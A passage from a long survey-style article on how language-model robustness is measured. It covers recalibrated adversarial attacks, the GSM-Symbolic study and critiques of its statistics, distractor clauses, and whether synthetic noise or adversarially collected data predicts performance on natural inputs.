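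| Same model, made overconfident | 88.96 | 54.35 | 65.60 |
| Same model, attacked after recalibration | 88.96 | 17.82 | 21.64 |
| DDi-AT training | 87.90 | 56.54 | 66.73 |
| DDi-AT training, attacked after recalibration | 87.90 | 18.36 | 22.89 |

Recalibration means choosing the temperature at which the model's confidence best fits its accuracy on a set of labelled examples. Raina and colleagues ran the attack on the recalibrated copy, then gave the altered texts it found to the original, overconfident model. That model failed on them too, so it already had the weaknesses. DDi-AT had seemed to triple accuracy under TextFooler, but nearly all of that gain disappeared.

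Very low confidence can also hinder a search, though it had a smaller effect on these attacks. Ordinary recalibration didn't fix this, so Raina and colleagues had to look for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage. Reusing altered texts that had fooled the ordinary model lowered the DDi-AT model's accuracy less than recalibration did.

Some improvements remain after recalibration. Training at a very high temperature raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, with both models recalibrated before the attack. All of these experiments used BERT-style classifiers, and Raina and colleagues leave open how much the problem affects generative models.

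Attack success rates can be too high or too low, and a single score may contain both errors. A rate of 20% could come from a robust model or from a search that missed attacks that would have worked. Some of the successes in a rate of 90% could be cases where the attack changed the meaning of the question and the model answered the new question correctly.

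## GSM-Symbolic, its re-evaluations and the objections to them

The kiwi problem may be a case of this. Mirzadeh and colleagues count the answer 185 as wrong because a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but a reader might wonder why the problem mentions the size of five kiwis if it makes no difference. The problem comes from GSM-NoOp, one of several test sets in their 2024 study. The study suggested that language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning, and posts about it drew millions of views. Two groups have since redone its statistical analysis, and a 2026 re-run tested newer models with new distractor clauses.

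### The 2024 results

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh and colleagues based their 100 templates on its test questions and used them to produce 50 sets of 100 problems, with one problem from each template in every set. They tested 25 models, from ones with 2 billion parameters up to OpenAI's o1-preview, and put eight solved examples before each problem.

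They also made harder sets by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a further price cut in a problem about the cost of a phone call. For GSM-NoOp ("no operation"), they added a distractor clause instead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Distractor clause |
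|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered most scores by a few points. Scores also varied between sets, and Gemma2-9b's best and worst differed by more than 12 points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The distractor clauses lowered scores far more. Even o1-preview scored 15 points lower than on the same kind of problem without them.

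Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved versions of the same question before the version with the distractor clause. Most of the loss in accuracy remained, although some weaker models improved a lot. The researchers define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and they suspect that models instead repeat steps seen in training. They conclude that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

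### Which drops exceed chance

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) points out that a score on 100 questions is only an estimate. If a model answers each question correctly with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct answers out of 100 has a variance of $100\,p(1-p)$. Under these assumptions, a model that gets 87 right could plausibly have a true success rate from 79% to 92%. Gemma2-9b-it's average of 79.1% on the new problems is just inside that range.

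Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the score of 87 as exact. Gemma2-9b-it's scores on the 50 new sets have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the standard error of their average is only $3/\sqrt{50}\approx 0.4$ points. That test would count a one-point gap as significant, and it found nearly all the models' drops significant.

The critics instead used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions and allows for chance variation in both. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems: Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2. Llama3-8b did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

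Two of those four results also look doubtful because the base model and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues report 25.6% on the new problems for both versions of Gemma-7b, although the base model scores 50% on the originals and the tuned one 33%. They report 74.6% for both versions of Llama3-8b. Someone may have entered one version's results for both. When another group later reran the test, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new problems, which nearly eliminated the largest drop in the study. Llama3-8b, which had appeared to improve on the new problems, lost almost 8 points.

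A drop that is too small to be significant for one model can still be real if most models show it. The critics looked for such a pattern in seven models, one from each family, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this consistent about one time in 21. It was 0.078 with the smallest models. The critics call this weak evidence of a general decline.

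The effect of the distractor clauses held up in every one of these tests. All 25 models did significantly worse with the clauses, and the p-value for each group of seven was 0.016, the lowest this test can give for seven models. It occurs only when all seven change in the same direction. The statistical criticism therefore does not undermine the study's most widely quoted result.

The critics acknowledge that their own assumption, that questions are independent and equally difficult, is also not strictly true. For Gemma2-9b-it, it predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points between sets, but the actual figure is 3.0. This is probably because a model almost always solves some templates and almost never solves others, so those templates add little variation. The critics had no results for individual questions, so they could not compare each original with its variants. A test that made this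 comparison could detect smaller drops, so the count of three may be too low.

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops in accuracy they report would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who really understands a problem will solve it again when only the names change, so chance should have little effect on the result. They accept that people also make mistakes, but think this is very rare on such simple problems. Gemma2-9b did not reliably solve the changed versions, even when it had solved the original question.

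This reply changes the question from whether the average fell to whether the model is consistent. An average can hide a lot of inconsistency on individual problems, and a model that fails a problem because a name changed from Sophie to Valeria is unreliable whatever its average. But the inconsistency alone doesn't show why the model fails. A model could choose the right steps every time and still make occasional arithmetic mistakes. The critics found that two of the tested models became less accurate at plain addition as the numbers got longer.

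Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the wider spread of scores on harder problems as a sign of pattern matching. The critics' formula shows that some widening is unavoidable as a model's success rate falls toward 50%. On 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of the score is 3 points at a success rate of 90% and 5 points at 50%.

Arithmetic errors don't explain the low averages on those harder problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers to the hardest set, and 97.1% were correct. At that rate, the model would solve even a problem with eight calculations 79% of the time if it made no other mistakes, but it scored 41.8%. It must often have chosen the wrong steps, although longer problems are harder for people too.

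### Question difficulty and larger numbers

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and kept the result for every question. They left out OpenAI's models and one other, so all 20 have downloadable weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Their analysis uses a mixed model, a statistical method that separates an effect shared by all questions from the difficulty of each one. For a question made from template $t$,

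$$\log\frac{\Pr[\text{correct}]}{1-\Pr[\text{correct}]}=\beta_0+\beta_1V+u_t.$$

$V$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and $\beta_1$ measures the effect of using a new version. The term $u_t$ is higher for easy templates and lower for hard ones. Without it, the analysis would treat 50 versions of one easy question as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

The result is easiest to read as an odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, where the odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For phi-2, the odds ratio is 0.23, so if it has a 50% chance of answering the original version of a question correctly, it has about a 19% chance on a new version. If it has a 99% chance on the original, it still has about a 96% chance on a new version. The same odds ratio therefore lowers a model's chance of a correct answer by many points on some questions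 and by few on others.

To measure uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and refitted their statistical model each time. They called an effect significant if it rarely changed direction between draws. Eight of the 20 language models had a significant drop. The researchers' first, simpler calculation had found ten, but it did not always reach a stable answer.

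Testing 20 models at the usual 5% level would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. After correcting for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant. But 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new problems than on the originals, though some by only a fraction of a point. The estimates for individual models are very uncertain because each has just 100 original answers to compare against. These results are compatible with a small general decline that the study could not detect in individual models.

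Some of that decline may come from larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate their method with a GSM8K problem in which a child has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. Their template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can never reproduce the original problem. For this template only, the critics in ICLR Blogposts estimated how often two models would get all three calculations right with these ranges and with ranges closer to the original values. The difference was 4.5 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini, whose whole drop was 5.9 points, but only 0.8 points for Llama3-8b-instruct.

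Długosz and colleagues checked all the templates, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the whole numbers in the original and new problems. The statistic is the largest difference, across all cutoffs, between the share of numbers below the cutoff in one set and the share in the other. It was 0.12, or 12 percentage points, and the new problems contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly.

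The next step added a measure of number size to the mixed model. This measure sums the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question, so each extra digit adds about one. The table shows how this affected the eight significant drops. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Original questions (%) | New versions (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | Still significant? |
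|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

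Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance of half of these drops. They are right about significance, but the odds ratios for Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it hardly changed, so those two drops seem to have become less certain but not much smaller. Number size explains a good part of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and little or none of it for the other six models.

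The remaining effects had no single cause. Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the eight solved examples and tested the eight models again. For five of them, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four new formats. Phi-2's drop persisted when it answered in ordinary language but disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic. This suggests trouble with arithmetic, even though the measure of number size had explained little of phi-2's drop. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

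These explanations are tentative because a new format changes several things at once, and Llama-3-8B often gave no answer under two of the formats. The scores also depend heavily on details of the set-up. Długosz and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but their score for Llama-3-8B on the new problems was 27 points below the published one. They think the most likely reason is that the model files have changed since 2024.

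None of this concerns the distractor clauses, which Długosz and colleagues left out of their study.

### Are the added clauses irrelevant?

The 2026 re-run tested how distractor clauses affected GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used ten versions of each of the 100 templates, for a total of 1,000 problems. GSM-NoOp was not public, so they had Opus 4.6 write a new distractor clause for each problem, using Mirzadeh and colleagues' three published examples as a guide. This left 945 usable problems.

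On the full set, the three models' scores fell about as much as in 2024, when GPT-4o lost 32 points. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 label each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 clauses (12.4%) as irrelevant. On problems with those clauses, the models scored 0 to 2 percentage points lower than on the same kind of problem without a clause, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

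In one rejected clause, a later review finds that three baskets by a basketball player called Qasim were worth two points each instead of three. Suppose the problem gives him ten three-point baskets (a number invented here for illustration), for a total of 30 points. The answer key still has 30, because the clause supposedly changes nothing. But the review takes one point off each of three baskets, so the natural answer is 27, and a model that gives it is marked wrong despite reading the problem well. The answer 30 would be right only if the count of ten already took the review into account.

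A clause that passed the audit mentions a 15% discount for anyone who buys at least 50 anchors. If the customer buys 12 anchors at $4 each, the discount does not apply, so the answer is $48 with or without the clause. A model that multiplies whenever it sees a discount would answer $40.80. Mirzadeh and colleagues had described this mistake as common, so the clause is a fair test of it, and no sensible reading of the problem makes $40.80 correct.

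The kiwi problem is harder to classify. The researchers behind the re-run defend models that subtract in such cases, arguing that a person would not normally mention the odd fruit unless it mattered. School problems encourage that expectation. Shi and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had mostly tested models on problems where all the information was relevant. A model can learn from such problems to use every number.

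Whether that is a reasonable assumption or a shortcut is partly a matter of taste, but 185 is a poor answer even if the assumption is reasonable. Someone unsure whether the small kiwis count could give the total and mention the doubt. o1-mini simply wrote that it needed to subtract them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' other two published examples show how much the wording matters. In one, a person buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost if the buyer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The "if" makes the donation sound like part of the question, so some people might do the same.

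In the other example, a shopper buys school supplies at prices the problem describes as current, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. This was a plain error, because last year's prices don't affect what he pays now, so ambiguity does not account for every failure in the 2024 study.

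To avoid arguing over whether each added sentence is relevant, Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems from graphs that record which quantities are needed to calculate which others. They then inserted distractors at chosen places, using quantities that do not lead to the answer. The models they tested were still significantly sensitive to these additions, both in the steps they chose and in their arithmetic, though training on strong distractors helped. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, where a prompting method added irrelevant variables to word problems, accuracy fell by about 26% in relative terms, and training on such problems again improved it. Models could therefore be distracted by irrelevant material, although neither result covers the models in the re-run.

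### Objections to the re-run

GPT-5.5 sorted the clauses by their relevance to the problem, and it comes from a different company than the model that wrote them. The researchers did not pick out by hand the problems that the models failed. Doing so would have made their result worthless, since removing difficult items from a test raises the score and removing easy ones lowers it.

The objection still holds in a subtler form, because GPT-5.5 may misjudge which details matter in the same way as the tested models. If language models generally tend to subtract the small kiwis, GPT-5.5 may also label the clause about them ambiguous. The audit would then remove the clauses that expose the weakness. No people labelled the clauses or solved the problems for comparison, so the re-run cannot rule this out.

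The researchers repeated the audit with Claude Opus, which accepted 36% of the clauses. The drops on this larger selection were also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the result is less likely to depend on one very strict auditor. But Opus 4.6 was also one of the tested models, and the two auditors agreed poorly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

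The sample is also small. If a model gets about 95% of problems right, its score on 117 independent problems could easily be 4 points too high or too low. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several problems may come from one template. The researchers' error margins account for these shared templates. Their data can rule out a loss anywhere near the original 32 points, but not a loss of 3 or 4 points.

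Newer models may also have trained on GSM8K or on the public GSM-Symbolic problems. A model that has memorized how to solve a problem could be more likely to ignore an added clause. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distractor clauses were new and the same models did badly on the full set, which used the same templates. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o also came out before the GSM-Symbolic study, which was published in October 2024, so it could not have trained on that study's problems, though it could have trained on the original GSM8K questions from 2021.

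The researchers acknowledge that the new clauses may differ from those in GSM-NoOp, but reply that scores on their full set fell by almost the same amount as in 2024, which suggests that the two sets are similar. This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence, because two sets could produce the same drop with different proportions of ambiguous clauses and clauses that are irrelevant but tempting. Only the original GSM-NoOp problems could settle the question, and the researchers have asked for their release.

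### What remains of the claim about reasoning

The re-run presents its result mainly as a correction for current models, but it also tested GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 study apart from the o1 models. GPT-4o too had no measurable trouble with the clauses that passed the audit. If the new clauses resemble the old ones, most of GPT-4o's 32-point drop came from disputable problems, and it was already wrong in 2024 to infer that the model could not tell relevant from irrelevant information.

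Nobody has repeated this check for the smaller models, so it is unknown how much of Phi-3-mini's fall from 80.7% to 18.0% comes from ambiguous clauses. The large drops are evidence about how models handle added details in word problems. Neither they nor the high scores of 2026 directly test the broader claim that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data, because a model can be easily distracted and still reason on other problems, or ignore every distractor and still rely on memorised solutions.

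The claim that changing names and numbers lowers scores is better supported than its critics sometimes suggest, but it is narrower than the claim that became famous. Many of the older models probably lost a few points, for reasons that differed between models. GPT-4o lost 0.1 points on the new problems compared with the originals, and o1-mini gained 1.5.

### What the episode says about use

None of these studies measured how often real requests contain irrelevant numbers, so their error rates cannot show how much such requests add to total error in real use.

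The rejected clauses may be more like ordinary requests than the accepted ones. People often mention details without saying what they want done with them. A customer who asks for the total of an order and adds that five items arrived damaged may want those items taken off the bill, or may only be complaining. A useful reply would be either a clarifying question or the total with its assumption stated.

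Like the original study, the re-run takes the last number in the response as the answer. A model that wrote "190, or 185 without the small ones" would therefore be marked wrong, as would one that subtracted the five without comment. The audited set leaves out ambiguous clauses, so a near-perfect score on it doesn't show how a model would handle items that contain them.

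## Whether results on constructed inputs predict results on natural ones

A developer who has fixed a model's errors on distractor clauses will want to know whether it now makes fewer mistakes on real messages. Finding out requires testing the same models on constructed and natural inputs, or training a model on one kind and testing it on the other. Some early studies of this kind used spelling mistakes in machine translation, because researchers could both invent mistakes and collect real ones.

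### Artificial and real spelling errors

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three systems on translation from German and Czech into English, and one of them on French as well. They made artificial errors by swapping neighbouring letters, shuffling the letters of a word, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from essays by language learners. They then misspelled every word in the test text for which they had a real error, about 40% to 50% of the words, which is more than almost anyone gets wrong at once.

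Both real and artificial errors made translations much worse. The French system's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 42.5 to 17.4 with real errors and to 8.3 with artificial keyboard errors. The keyboard errors may have done more harm partly because they affected nearly every word.

In German, the three systems ranked in the same order on letter swaps, keyboard errors and real errors. In Czech, the order on real errors was the reverse of the order on swaps and keyboard errors, though less than two points separated the systems on real errors. Three systems are too few to settle whether rankings on constructed errors predict rankings on real ones.

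The training experiments give clearer evidence. The table shows BLEU scores for the French system after Belinkov and Bisk trained it on different versions of the same text.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Letter swaps | 39.0 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real errors | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Shuffled letters, keyboard errors and real errors | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

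In Belinkov and Bisk's tests, training on keyboard errors almost eliminated the system's trouble with those errors but did not help with real ones. Training on real errors did help, though the system may have memorised some of them, because the same misspelling could appear in both the training and test text. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the real German errors and found that a third came from spelling by sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third from leaving out letters, neither of which their artificial errors included.

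In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) altered about 40% of the training words by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping letters at random. On German text with as many real misspellings as possible, this raised the translation score from 12.5 to 23.3, which reversed half of the drop the misspellings had caused. It reversed 28% of the drop for French and 21% for Czech. Deletions mattered most, and without them the German score was only 15.0. Training on artificial errors can therefore improve translation of text with real ones, if the artificial errors are similar enough.

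The benefit shrank when errors were rarer. With misspellings in 2.4% of the German words, the training raised the score by 0.2 points, but it lowered the score on clean text by 0.7. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried unaltered Reddit posts, where the training made no significant difference. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 in the other direction. They call this result preliminary. A plausible explanation is that misspellings are not especially common in these posts, which differ from edited text mainly in their new words, grammar, emoticons and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", so even a realistic test of misspellings would miss most of the differences.

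### SQuAD questions about news, Reddit posts and product reviews

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each by repeating the procedure behind SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They changed the source of the text and kept everything else as similar as they could. The four sources were other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The passages are natural data, but paid workers wrote the questions for the test.

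They ran more than 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard, and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in models' new scores explained by a straight-line fit to their original SQuAD scores.

| New test set | Average loss for models (F1 points) | Loss for people (F1 points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
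| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.91 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 |

Models' scores fell far more than people's on questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, so the new questions can't simply have been harder for everyone. But the models that did best on SQuAD generally did best on the new sets too. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about product reviews could have learned a lot from SQuAD scores, as long as they didn't expect the same scores on reviews.

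Miller and colleagues also ran these models on AddSent, Jia and Liang's test with distracting sentences. R² was only about 0.73 on AddSent and 0.79 on the version that adds one sentence at random. The constructed tests therefore measured something that the ordinary score did not fully capture. That could be a weakness that also matters on product reviews, or one specific to sentences of this kind.

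The study did not compare AddSent scores with Amazon scores directly, but its figures limit what such a comparison could show. Let $r_A$ be the correlation between SQuAD and AddSent scores, and $r_N$ the correlation between SQuAD and Amazon scores. If both cover the same models, the correlation between AddSent and Amazon scores must lie between

$$r_Ar_N-\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_N^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad r_Ar_N+\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_N^2)}.$$

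With $r_A^2=0.73$ and $r_N^2=0.89$, the correlation between AddSent and Amazon scores must lie between 0.63 and 0.98. Models that did well on AddSent must therefore have tended to do well on Amazon reviews, but this is unsurprising because better models tend to do better on everything. The published correlations don't show whether a model that does better on AddSent than its SQuAD score predicts also does better than predicted on Amazon reviews. At 0.98 every such model would, and at 0.63 every such model would do worse than predicted.

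### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure for this kind of surprise. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on a shifted test beyond what its accuracy on the ordinary test predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the typical accuracy on the shifted test for models with a given accuracy on the ordinary test. Researchers estimate $\beta$ by fitting a line through the results of many models not specially trained for robustness.

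Suppose that model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that models with A's ordinary accuracy typically score 69% on the shifted test, and models with B's typically score 80%. A's effective robustness is then +6 points and B's is −4. B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test, so a company choosing between them might reasonably pick B. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method has made models less sensitive to the shift or only better in general.

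Similarly, two versions of the model XLNet scored almost the same on SQuAD (95.1 and 94.9) but four points apart on Amazon (81.7 and 85.7). Any reasonable line relating SQuAD scores to Amazon scores would predict nearly the same Amazon score for both.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers, most of them trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Their constructed tests used photos altered with blur, fog or noise, or with tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier. Their natural tests used unaltered photos, including ImageNetV2, a new set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

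Among classifiers with special robustness training or extra training data, effective robustness on altered photos was a poor predictor of effective robustness on the new photos in ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for blur, fog and similar changes, and −0.05 for the calculated attacks. Some classifiers had become much better at handling altered photos but improved little or not at all on new ones. Only training on much larger and more varied collections helped on several natural tests, though not always.

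The correlations may also be low because there was little variation to predict, since even the most robust classifiers beat their predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 by only about two points. Averaging results over many alterations may also hide the ones that predict well. Brightness changes and some kinds of blur were better predictors than the rest, although classifiers trained on those changes did not gain much on new photos.

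On video, resistance to constructed attacks did predict some robustness to natural changes. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring frames that look alike to people and scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst. Classifiers trained to resist calculated attacks exceeded the accuracy predicted from their ordinary accuracy, a margin called effective robustness, by an average of 6.7 points in one video set and 4.9 in the other. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, much as an attacked photo differs from the original. But the same training lowered ordinary accuracy so much that, in the first set, the attack-resistant versions of one classifier were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the standard version.

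Natural images can also give misleading results if researchers select them adversarially. ImageNet-A contains real photos that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photos in ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. For more accurate classifiers, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

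These results concern images, where a small change to every pixel can leave a picture looking the same. Text has no exact equivalent, so the correlations may not carry over to language models. Taori and colleagues also warn against using their results to dismiss work on attacks, which are a security problem when an attacker chooses the input.

### Training on questions written to fool a model

Model-in-the-loop collection is meant to produce harder training data as well as harder tests. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment to find out whether that data helps models on other data, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia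 passages and wrote five questions for each. The first two groups earned a 15-cent bonus for every question that fooled the model.

Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets to separate the effect of writers trying to fool the model from the effect of selecting the questions that succeeded. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the second contained the same number of questions chosen at random from those by the same group of writers, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third contained the same number by the ordinary writers. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from RoBERTa after training on each set. AdversarialQA is the earlier collection of questions written to fool BERT, RoBERTa or BiDAF.

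| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions by the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa as target | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| AdversarialQA, BiDAF as target | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |

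Training on adversarial questions improved results on AdversarialQA and on DROP, whose makers had also used a model to reject easy questions. It mostly made RoBERTa worse on the other datasets. Among the 12 datasets from other sources, RoBERTa trained on questions that fooled BERT beat RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions only on DROP. On nine of the 12, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six of those the gap was more than ten points. Someone choosing between these versions by AdversarialQA score would have picked the one that did worse on nearly every other dataset.

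Natural Questions is the most relevant of these datasets to real use because its questions come from Google searches. Kaushik and colleagues write that adversarial and ordinary training gave comparable results on it. This is true for RoBERTa when trained on the random adversarial questions, but training only on the successful ones left all three tested models between 6 and 11 points behind ordinary training.

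Selecting only the questions that fooled BERT seems to have distorted the mix. BERT was apparently good at questions about dates and people, so fewer of those fooled it. In one held-out sample, 50 of the selected questions began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. A model trained on the selected questions gets little practice on questions that other people often ask.

This disadvantage comes partly from using adversarial data alone, and it shrank when Kaushik and colleagues added the new questions to the 23,100 they already had. BERT's shortfall on SQuAD from training on successful adversarial questions fell from about 14 points to 9. For RoBERTa, adding random adversarial questions worked at least as well as adding ordinary ones on several datasets. Mixing adversarial examples into varied training data is therefore less risky than training on them alone, but the experiment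 gives little reason to expect a general gain.

### New data sources and constructed sets in the same models

Larger models made some of these problems disappear. Gupta and colleagues collected pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers on robustness and ran 19 models on them. For 14 pairs whose training and test sets came from different sources, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than three points on the test from the other source. They advise researchers to stop using those pairs to study robustness.

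Several constructed sets remained difficult. Among models that scored at least 85% on ordinary test data, the best result on the third round of Adversarial NLI was 49.6%. The best result was 50.9% on PAWS-QQP, which tests whether models can tell if two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. Scores were much higher on some other constructed sets, with the best model reaching 98.9% on the word-overlap part of HANS and 95.7% on the edited film reviews from the contrast sets.

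Models also struggled with some new sources. Those trained on MNLI did well on SNLI but poorly on DNLI, which is based on dialogue. Their low scores on Adversarial NLI would therefore have correctly predicted their difficulty with DNLI but not their good results on SNLI. In claim checking and paraphrase recognition, scores still fell sharply for nearly all the dataset pairs.

In reading comprehension, the best score fell further on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, than on AddSent, a constructed attack. The best score on AddSent was 84.1, about 10 points below that model's ordinary score. The best on NewsQA was 66.6, a loss of about 25 points. Some of that loss comes from differences between the datasets, since Miller and colleagues note that people's scores also differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. Models lost only 3.8 points on average on their own news questions,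 which they collected in the same way as SQuAD's. A large drop on a new dataset may have as much to do with how people wrote the questions as with the text they read.

Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the models that did best on constructed sets also held up best on new sources. They found that failures on one kind of test can occur without failures on the other, but they did not report a correlation comparable to the one for images.

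### Misspelled mathematics problems in 2025

More recent evidence on typing errors comes from Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*. They gave mathematics problems to six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, all much smaller than that year's leading models. They inserted random punctuation at three strengths and used typos from the R²ATA benchmark, where a program puts keyboard mistakes into important words to make a model fail. To test human errors, they replaced words with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, as Belinkov and Bisk had done.

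The models averaged 68.8% on clean problems. The heaviest punctuation lowered this to 65.2%, the R²ATA typos to 66.9% and the human misspellings to 60.6%. Here the constructed tests made the models look more robust than the human misspellings did, even though a program had chosen the R²ATA typos to lower accuracy.

The comparison is less natural than it looks, because the misspellings were extremely dense. One problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs por day" and later changes "She" to "The", "and" to "Rand" and "with" to "Width". In the original, Janet eats three eggs, uses four for muffins and sells the remaining nine for $18. The model read the four as a number of muffins and answered $26, an understandable mistake given how garbled the sentence was. Alavi and colleagues suggest that misspellings do more harm than punctuation because they change the words themselves. That may be right,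 but they tested misspellings at only one density, so the amount of damage to the text could explain much of the difference.

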